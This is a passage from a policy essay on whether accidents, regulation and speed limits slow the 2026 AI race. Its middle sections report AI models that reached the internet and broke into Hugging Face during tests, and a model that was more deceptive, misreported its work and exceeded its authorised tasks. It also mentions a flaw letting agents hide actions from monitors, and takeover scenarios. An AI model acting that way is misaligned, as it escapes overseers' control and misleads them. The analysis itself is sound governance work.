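The argument assumes that followers depend on the leader's newest models. Nathan Lambert questions this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considers most distillation routine work, such as cleaning up existing data, that a developer could do with many different models. He also thinks the copying campaigns that Anthropic has described had very mixed effects. Chinese developers have made important advances of their own. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan listed several designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the computing power a model needs. If such work accounts for most of China's progress, a delay in American releases would slow that progress very little.

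Some imitation would also continue during a delay. Spies can still steal the weights of a model that a company keeps in-house, and employees can describe its methods to friends. For released models, Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that developers can block direct attacks more easily than they can stop someone from buying other people's conversations with the model. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese resellers provide access to Anthropic's model Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

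Better defences against copying weaken the argument from the other direction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new measures have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. The measures hide the model's reasoning, but customers can still see the code it writes and the tools it uses, which is much of what a copier wants.

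If the defences last, the American lead might widen to about 13 months, but slowing the leader would no longer slow its followers. A six-month halt in development would then shorten that lead by the full six months. The US could use this larger lead for safety only once, whereas the smaller lead it would have without the defences would partly renew itself.

Drafting behind a leader may also help followers learn to advance on their own. According to Epoch AI, copying a leader's methods or training on its outputs mainly helps a developer catch up, and the developer needs faster innovation of its own to have a chance of overtaking. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. He banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying would make it hard to surpass Claude. But Epoch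 adds that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the leader later. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries about copied models that are good enough to do AI research. The Chinese company MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped train itself.

A slower leader might also encourage its followers to speed up. China has shown little interest in slowing down in response. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that when Dario Amodei proposed that American companies pace themselves, the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed the idea as a bid for profit. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, said on the programme that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Drafting doesn't require China's agreement. But a visible lead of a month or two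 might look like a chance to overtake, and drafting can't stop a government from spending more to try.

### Which way does the gap push?

The gap between leader and followers affects how other feedback loops behave, but it is not itself a restraining loop, because escalation does not trigger a change in it when all developers speed up equally.

A narrow gap adds to the pressure when first place brings most of the reward, precautions slow development and the leader knows that a rival is close. These conditions, from Armstrong and colleagues, fit American companies, which keep overtaking one another, better than they fit the US and China. If only one American company held back a model, it might slow its Chinese imitators, but another American company with enough computing power to manage without copying could overtake it. ChinaTalk's argument therefore supports a rule for all American developers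 much better than it supports restraint by one.

A narrow gap may reduce the pressure to race when the danger is shared and rivals can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, for example, a follower stops racing once it has caught up. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race between the US and China would be destabilising, and wants a larger American lead. As an American developer, it would benefit from policies that produced one. A larger lead might give American companies room to be careful, but it could also make Chinese companies hurry.

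How much of its lead the US could safely give up by slowing down depends on how much of China's progress is borrowed. The defences that American companies introduced in the autumn of 2026 might have tested this, since a sharp slowdown in China would suggest that it had borrowed a lot. But the US restricted chip rentals at about the same time, so either could explain a wider gap.

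## Do accidents make developers and governments slow down?

The disasters in the game-theory models end the race for everyone. The AI accidents of 2026 did far less damage, so developers and governments could respond to them. Such accidents could set off two restraining loops. In the first, racing makes accidents more likely (+), an accident makes the developer stop to repair its safeguards (+), and the repairs slow development (−). The second is the grievance loop from the AI Safety Camp model, with accidents as the harm that leads to regulation. Both loops are balancing if every link holds.

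Developers responded to accidents much faster than governments did in 2026. OpenAI stopped some work on the day it discovered an accident, and its pauses in training mostly lasted a few weeks. Governments took about ten weeks to reach voluntary agreements, and at the end of November the head of Anthropic was still proposing an outline for a federal law.

### Slow to notice, quick to act

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on its own computers. Without being told to, the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May. After the models' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests within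 days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the cause, and the company admitted its part two days later.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, nearly eight weeks after the first signs. The leaders who dealt with the early July outage had not understood what the models were doing. Deciding to pause sooner would have saved a day at most, but recognizing the problem sooner might have prevented the break-in.

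OpenAI has tried to shorten this part of the delay. Its new monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and should stop the run if they can't. The system helps only with behaviour that its monitors can detect.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Astra had no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development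 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra test results as reasons for the slowdown, so it was not a response to the accident alone.

Anthropic's pauses followed accidents involving its own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test.

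| Trigger | Action | Time to act | Duration | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: alert about the break-in, 19 July | Stopped the tests involved, then other runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Same day for the tests | Varied; many Astra runs still paused on 18 August | Runs that met new security rules |
| OpenAI: the same break-in | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Probably 16 days or less | Two weeks | Training, with wider monitoring |
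| OpenAI: the break-in and the Astra finding | Held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | No start date published | Until 28 August, 40 days after the alert | The large run; some small experiments stayed on hold |
| OpenAI: Astra finding, 6 August | Slowed Astra's development | One day | Until stronger safeguards were ready | GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
| OpenAI: a research model reached the internet, 20 September | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models | Same day | 11 days | Both, on 1 October, without internet access |
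| OpenAI: poor results in internal tests | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, confirmed on 28 September | No test date published | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: break-ins reported on 30 July | Paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Within 32 days | No end date announced by 31 August | In-house tests, after a brief pause |
| Anthropic: the same break-ins | Paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Within 32 days | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning; some high-risk environments stayed paused |

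Some of these intervals are estimates. On 18 August, OpenAI described its two-week pause in the past tense, which suggests the pause began by 4 August. OpenAI later gave the date it restarted the large run. Anthropic's 32 days run from its first report to its announcement of the pauses on 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes what had resumed by then.

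OpenAI slowed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests, with no accident involved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Tests have a large advantage over accidents because they can restrain a developer before any harm occurs. But they also miss things. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found, and it has since added tests for that behaviour.

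OpenAI had also paused a model before outsiders knew that it was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how staff lost access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work in early April, around the time it decided not to release Mythos to the public. Counting all safety work after July as a response to the July accidents would therefore overstate their effect.

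Some of the paused work was safety work. Anthropic's outside hacking tests help find dangerous abilities before release. Pausing them lowers the chance of another accident during a test, but it leaves the company knowing less about its models and does not slow their development. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

The companies might have had other motives. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions that they may want to control spending before selling shares to the public, may have run out of computing power, or may hope to shut out competitors. These motives are hard to rule out for August, when OpenAI slowed several kinds of work over several weeks. They fit the September pause less well, because it began on the day of a breach and ended after OpenAI had repaired and tested its defences.

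### How much time did OpenAI lose?

OpenAI says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. As an upper-end illustration, the two-week and 11-day pauses can be counted as complete stops, totaling 25 days. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier illustration, it would be about 13% lower than it would have been without the stops. Every later milestone would arrive 25 days late, and growth would continue at its old rate. The real loss could be smaller, because other research continued, or larger, because the biggest run waited until 28 August.

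Monitoring is a more permanent burden on OpenAI. The company estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. With a given supply of chips, OpenAI could therefore run about five-sixths as much as before. If the amount it can run doubles every four months, monitoring sets the company back by about one month, once. A steady 20% overhead doesn't grow as the race speeds up, so it fails the growth test. To slow the rate of growth, the percentage would have to keep rising as models became more capable.

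Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI even less. The company had planned to release it in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and planned more releases. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol followed at OpenAI's developer conference, which opened the day after the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

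The replacement was also more powerful than the Astra already on sale. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models reached the critical level for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Those measures limit what customers can do with a model, but the complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was that the model itself exceeded its instructions and misreported its work.

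It is also unclear how well the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences during the September pause, found new flaws and fixed them before restarting. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

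### Did rivals slow down too?

The escalation diagram has two developers, and a pause by one restrains the race only if the other doesn't compensate. Google, whose models were not involved in these accidents, released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Argon came out on 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training, Carbon in late October, and Neon on 18 November, one day after GPT-6.2. Google did limit access to Argon, which Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* describes as the most powerful of the four and open only to selected organisations. Anyone could use the other three, though only the fast Hydrogen model was free.

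Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, between September and mid-November. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many test results into Intelligence Index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) and Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) give these scores at each model's highest setting:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score |
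|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By mid-November | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 61 |

OpenAI fell behind two rivals in the weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its next flagship passed Google's but not Anthropic's. This is consistent with the accident slowing one company while the others carried on. The evidence is weaker for development than for releases, because a model released in October may have finished most of its training before September. If Google or Anthropic slowed training in the autumn, the effect might not appear until 2027.

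The companies also gave one another little chance to respond to their pauses. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had apparently ended, and Anthropic announced its own after most of its reinforcement learning had resumed. But a rival could have matched OpenAI's delay of its largest run, or its September pause, which became public before it ended. Clark notes in *Import AI 468* that each firm in *Racing to Ruin* would like to stop second, and firms can't follow a rival's pause if they don't hear about it until later.

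Anthropic's pauses do not show that it was following OpenAI either. It had its own accidents to respond to, and each company might have paused without knowing what the other was doing.

### Does the company's response pass the three tests?

Escalation plausibly makes accidents more likely. OpenAI admits that it had not applied its monitoring to all training and testing in which models used tools, and a company under less pressure might have extended it sooner. But these accidents happened during safety tests, several of which deliberately ran models without their usual safeguards. A mistake in an outside tester's setup caused Anthropic's three break-ins, and a configuration error caused OpenAI's September breach. Such mistakes are more dangerous with more capable models, whether or not a race produced those capabilities. The trigger is therefore credible, although a developer without rivals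 could have had the same accidents.

The response slows the company that had the accident, at least briefly, so it passes the direction test for that company. The evidence for the whole industry is mixed, because Google's releases continued and OpenAI had new catching up to do afterwards.

The growth test requires that worse accidents cause longer or broader pauses. After the outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing within days. After the break-in, it paused some training for two weeks and its largest run for longer. The September breach did less damage than the break-in, but OpenAI paused training and internal use of all its most capable models. It may have become more cautious after the break-in, or the September breach may have hurt its reputation more because it came so soon afterward. Three episodes at one company are too few to tell which explanation is right,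 or to predict how the company would respond after many more accidents.

Repeated accidents might also lose their effect. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though many of these cases may have been old, since the company had been searching its records since July. It continued training while it disclosed them. This is good news if better repairs had made further pauses unnecessary, but it could also mean that staff had become used to such accidents and were less restrained by them.

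### What governments did

Government pressure slowed at least one release before the July accident. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI scheduled them for release on 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

This makes it hard to tell what later measures owe to the accident. Several important laws were also already under way:

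| Measure | Date | Relation to the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, including powers to fine developers of general-purpose models | Adopted in 2024; powers begin on 2 August 2026 | Earlier law |
| Postponement of some EU duties on high-risk AI | Proposed in November 2025 | Earlier plan to loosen the timetable |
| California's SB 53, on safety plans and incident reports | Signed in September 2025 | Earlier law |
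| New York's RAISE Act, on similar duties | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Earlier law |
| Demis Hassabis's proposed body to test frontier models | 14 July 2026 | Before Hugging Face's disclosure |
| White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release | August 2026 | Later, but concerns about GPT-5.6 came first |
| US–China channel for reporting AI incidents | September 2026 | Later; sets up communication |
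| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Later; voluntary |
| Dario Amodei's outline for a federal law | 30 November 2026 | Later; a proposal |

The EU's powers were due to begin 12 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, but the date had been fixed two years earlier. The start date alone is therefore not evidence of the restraining loop, and a simple count could easily mislead by including it. An accident might still influence how strictly officials use such powers, and an observer could look for that in investigations and fines.

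The incident channel and the accord are more plausibly responses, since both came after July. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI's admission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. With such evaluators, outsiders could notice problems sooner. But neither the accord nor the channel limits how fast a company may develop AI, so neither passes the direction test unless the information it produces leads someone to slow down.

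The White House's vetting plan could pass that test for releases, because a failed check would delay a model, as the government's concerns delayed GPT-5.6. But developers could keep training during the delay, and outsiders would wait longer to see what they had built. Whether vetting became stricter as the race intensified would depend on the standard officials used and how many models they could examine at once.

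Amodei's outline goes further and would require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on speed. It appeared 132 days after OpenAI's admission, and Congress would still have had to write and pass a bill and pay someone to enforce it. In the earlier illustration, a restraint had about six months to take effect. That time would run out in January 2027 if counted from OpenAI's admission, but it ran out in November if counted from the first signs in late May.

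Companies can shorten the government's delay by reporting sooner. Axios quotes a White House official confirming that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. A government that relies on voluntary reports will hear soonest from the companies most willing to slow down, and perhaps much later from the others. Incident-reporting laws such as California's reduce this difference, but they can't help with an accident that a company hasn't noticed.

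So far, the evidence that government responses restrain the race is weak. Accidents and dangerous capabilities gave officials reasons to act, but most of the new measures encourage reporting and oversight without slowing development. None has been in place long enough to show whether governments would tighten it as racing increased.

### The argument that foreign rivals will not stop

Opponents of regulation can respond to any accident by arguing that rivals abroad will continue regardless. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and traces this belief through American politics in 2025. President Trump treated AI safeguards as a threat to American leadership, and Vice President Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In May, the House of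 Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters argued that the US might otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law, but it would have threatened state rules such as SB 53, which California adopted in September.

The argument describes an escalation loop that runs through both countries' safety rules. When country A speeds up, country B becomes more afraid of falling behind (+), so B weakens its rules (−), which lets B speed up (−). B's speed then affects A through the same three links. The full loop has four minus signs, an even number, so it is reinforcing.

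The strength of this deregulation loop depends on how much each country reacts to the other. If each country loosens its rules enough to gain 0.8 months for every month its rival gains, each round of deregulation is smaller than the last and the loop dies out. If each gains 1.1 months instead, the rounds get larger. An accident could weaken the loop by making governments less willing to give up rules, but only if they worry more about the accident than about their rival.

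Abiri disputes three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice, including that deregulation can secure a lasting lead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Chinese models still trailed by several months, however, and someone who thinks the final months of a race will decide everything might value a short lead more because it is short. Abiri's point is strongest against people who would permanently give up safety rules for a temporary gain.

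He also disputes that regulation slows innovation. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty about liability, and he cites research on environmental regulation that has generally found small effects on competitiveness. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation would let China win the race, but if regulation doesn't slow developers, it can't slow the race. It could still reduce risk-taking, for instance by requiring better isolation during tests. Supporters of regulation therefore have to say whether they want safer development at the same pace or slower development, since evidence that regulation does little to slow innovation supports only the first.

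The third assumption is that the first country to develop advanced AI will be safer. Abiri replies that a country racing without safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems it can't control. The July break-in is a small example. An American developer's own models attacked another company and then reached further into the developer's systems. The break-in shows that a lead doesn't protect a country from its own technology, but it isn't evidence that a foreign rival would slow down too.

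Amodei makes a narrower version of the foreign-rival argument. He opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he supports slowing it enough to manage the risks. He also supports cooperating with China on safety and continuing to limit chip exports. On this view, the closer a foreign rival is, the less the restraint should be allowed to slow development. The restraint would then be weakest in a close race, when the AI Safety Camp participants and others would most want it to be strong.

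In the loop described earlier, a growing industry gains money and influence, which it can use to lobby for weaker rules. Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He quotes OpenAI's 2025 advice to the US government, in which the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". By August 2026, OpenAI was publicly defending a slower pace. The accidents may have changed its view, although it could support slower development and still oppose particular laws.

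Companies may also lobby for rules. Anthropic has already accepted the cost of embedded evaluators, and a law would impose that cost on its competitors too. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support regulation, though that doesn't mean the regulation is bad. A law's effect on the race depends on what it requires. A rule that small competitors can't afford might reduce the number of developers without slowing the rest.

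### When an accident speeds up the race

An accident that hurts one developer can help its rivals. If customers lose confidence in OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can win them by releasing sooner. OpenAI then returns from its pause in a worse position, which in the escalation diagram leads a developer to try harder. At launch, OpenAI charged 20% less per unit of text for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. Competition alone may explain that price cut, so the autumn's releases show only that an accident could intensify the race in this way.

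More directly, an AI system that can break into well-protected computers also shows governments and companies that they may need equally capable systems to protect themselves. OpenAI warned after the July break-in that many other models, including openly available ones, would soon have comparable abilities. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Google already offers a version of Neon to approved security specialists for finding and repairing software flaws.

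In this loop, more capable AI causes more serious accidents (+), accidents increase demand for AI defences (+), and that demand funds more capable AI (+). Every link is positive, so an accident adds to the race. The loop would be weaker if defenders used specialised tools that did little to advance general capability, and stronger if the newest frontier model were the best defender. Buyers may conclude that it is after watching a frontier model defeat another company's security.

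A government that learns of an accidental break-in may also conclude that a deliberate one would be even more effective, and invest in the ability to carry one out. The US–China channel might help if the two governments use it to explain that an attack was an accident. Otherwise, the victim could mistake the attack for an act of the developer's government and speed up its own programme in response.

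## Can a speed limit on AI development act as a restraining loop?

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their employees proposed limiting how fast developers may improve their models or how capable those models may become. Unlike an accident, these limits would restrain developers before something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability.

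The plans of 2026 followed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Inc. Russia, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The letter would help make a restraint possible without imposing one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of AI agents could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he thought an extra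 year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Rivals have more reason to believe a company's promise to slow down if outsiders can check it, though evaluators alone don't slow anyone down.

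Amodei thought some agreements between companies would need government support for legal reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies could start without a new law or an exemption from competition rules. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI had begun writing "safety cases" before large reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is an explicit argument that a training run is safe enough. Both men said pacing AI development did not mean stopping it.

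### What a waiting period does

Amodei's November outline for a federal law includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

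A wait lengthens the cycle in which one model helps to build the next. Suppose a developer normally takes T days to get from one model to the next, and each model improves on the last by the same factor. If all work on capability stops for w days after each model, a cycle takes T + w days, and the growth rate falls by the fraction

w/(T + w)

If a cycle takes 120 days, a 14-day wait slows growth by 14/134, or about 10%. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, slows it by 75/195, or about 38%. If capability doubles in each cycle, the 75-day wait raises the doubling time from 120 days to 195. In the earlier illustration of delayed restraints, that would extend the time available for a slower measure, such as a new law, from about six months to a little over nine.

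These percentages are upper bounds because work on capability would continue during the wait. Researchers could still use older models. Anthropic also exempts safety work with the new model, and some of that work may improve capability too. If research continues at a fraction f of its usual speed, the wait delays progress by only (1 − f)w days. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Based on that figure, losing all AI help would roughly halve the speed of research, and losing only the newest model should slow it less.

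| Research speed during the wait | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 38% |
| 50% of normal, as without any AI help | 6% | 24% |
| 80% of normal, with help from older models | 2% | 11% |

The wait would matter more if AI shortened the cycle. With a 30-day cycle, the upper bounds rise to 32% for a 14-day wait and 71% for a 75-day wait. A developer that had to wait 75 days after each model could complete fewer than five cycles a year, however fast research became. Older models would also be worse substitutes if each new model were a bigger improvement. Each new frontier model triggers the wait, and the wait takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle, so it can pass the growth test that a fixed fine fails.

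A developer could still weaken the speed limit. The rule limits how often a new model can help build another, but not how much better each model is, so a developer might make fewer, larger improvements. It might also divide an improvement into updates too small to count as advancing the frontier.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a simulation from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. In the simulation, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians from wide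 ranges.

A wait can also reduce risk-taking without slowing research much. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's argument that even 14 days prevents "the tightest version of the RSI loop" (recursive self-improvement), in which a new model starts improving its successor immediately. The wait gives people a chance to find a fault in a model before it can affect the next one, if 14 days is long enough.

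### A later start to training

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". He said that no incident had prompted the delay. During this time, Anthropic moved staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

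If all progress had stopped for those six weeks, later milestones would arrive 42 days late. Lifland's simulation puts the delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is shorter because Anthropic continued its research, and when training begins it can use any better methods it developed while waiting.

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security in January. This condition could turn a single delay into a restraining loop. More capable models need better protection, so if Anthropic always waited for that protection before training, faster progress would bring longer delays. One postponement can't show that the company would do this repeatedly, and outsiders would struggle to check when training would otherwise have started.

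### A limit on capability

Reece points out that OpenAI's proposals concern how capable AI may become, while Amodei's concern how fast it gets there. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model predicts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Over N tokens,

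log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and less than 2.2.

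Pachocki thinks that small improvements in this score can bring large and unexpected abilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* describes how OpenAI's models began answering long-standing mathematical questions after an upgrade to a model with a score of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and stay within it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning.

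Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, support such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would measure how well people can monitor a model. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

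A threshold of this kind can be a strong restraining loop. Suppose the monitoring milestone is 24 months away. A developer that reaches the limit in 18 months must wait six months, while one that races there in 12 must wait a year. The effect resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. But the threshold has no effect until a developer gets close to it, and companies might hurry to reach it first. They might also accept weaker evidence of safety once waiting became expensive. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

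Perplexity alone is a doubtful basis for the limit. Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including that developers test their models on different data and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains from teaching a model to reason before it answers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, which might capture those gains, but developers would then have to agree on those measurements too.

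### Limits on computing power and risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the US government. The group would begin with a temporary pause if dangerous capabilities were close, then use either compute shares or the rule on older models while working towards a limit on risk.

| Option | Example of the rule | Response if the race speeds up |
|---|---|---|
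| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | None; the rule is already at its maximum |
| Compute shares | At least 70% goes to serving customers and 25% to published safety research | None, unless the government changes the shares |
| Older models only | Companies use only models trained at least nine months ago for AI research | The rule holds back more progress |
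| Risk ceiling | Each company's activities carry less than a 1% existential risk a month | Companies must slow down or add safeguards as risk rises |

The compute shares leave 5% for improving capabilities. Because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, the group would make companies publish the results and most of the code from the 25% set aside for safety. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors.

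Constant shares do not respond to AI progress. If a company doubles its supply of chips, its 5% also doubles in absolute terms. The group therefore wants the government to add feedback by measuring capabilities and adjusting the shares. It also acknowledges that most of the extra time from constant shares comes while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable.

The rule on older models is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. As the group points out, such a rule has little effect if recursive self-improvement is slow, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development have less reason to oppose it. The rule also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve its own aims. And if companies sell new models during the wait, the public sees them before they contribute to AI research, which reduces the problem of deployment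 lag.

The risk ceiling responds most directly to danger. Outside assessors would estimate the chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would require each company to stay below a limit. The example limit of 1% a month is high, since three companies at that level for 18 months would together create a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group thinks the US might hold the total risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed, and it chose the 1% figure to match.

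The group also suggests that the US could tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. A rule meant to restrain the race at home could then allow US developers to speed up in response to China.

### When a promise depends on rivals

Voluntary restraints have already shown this weakness. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early departure from it. In May 2025, Anthropic released a model that needed the third level of safeguards, although it had not defined the fourth level in the detail it had promised. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

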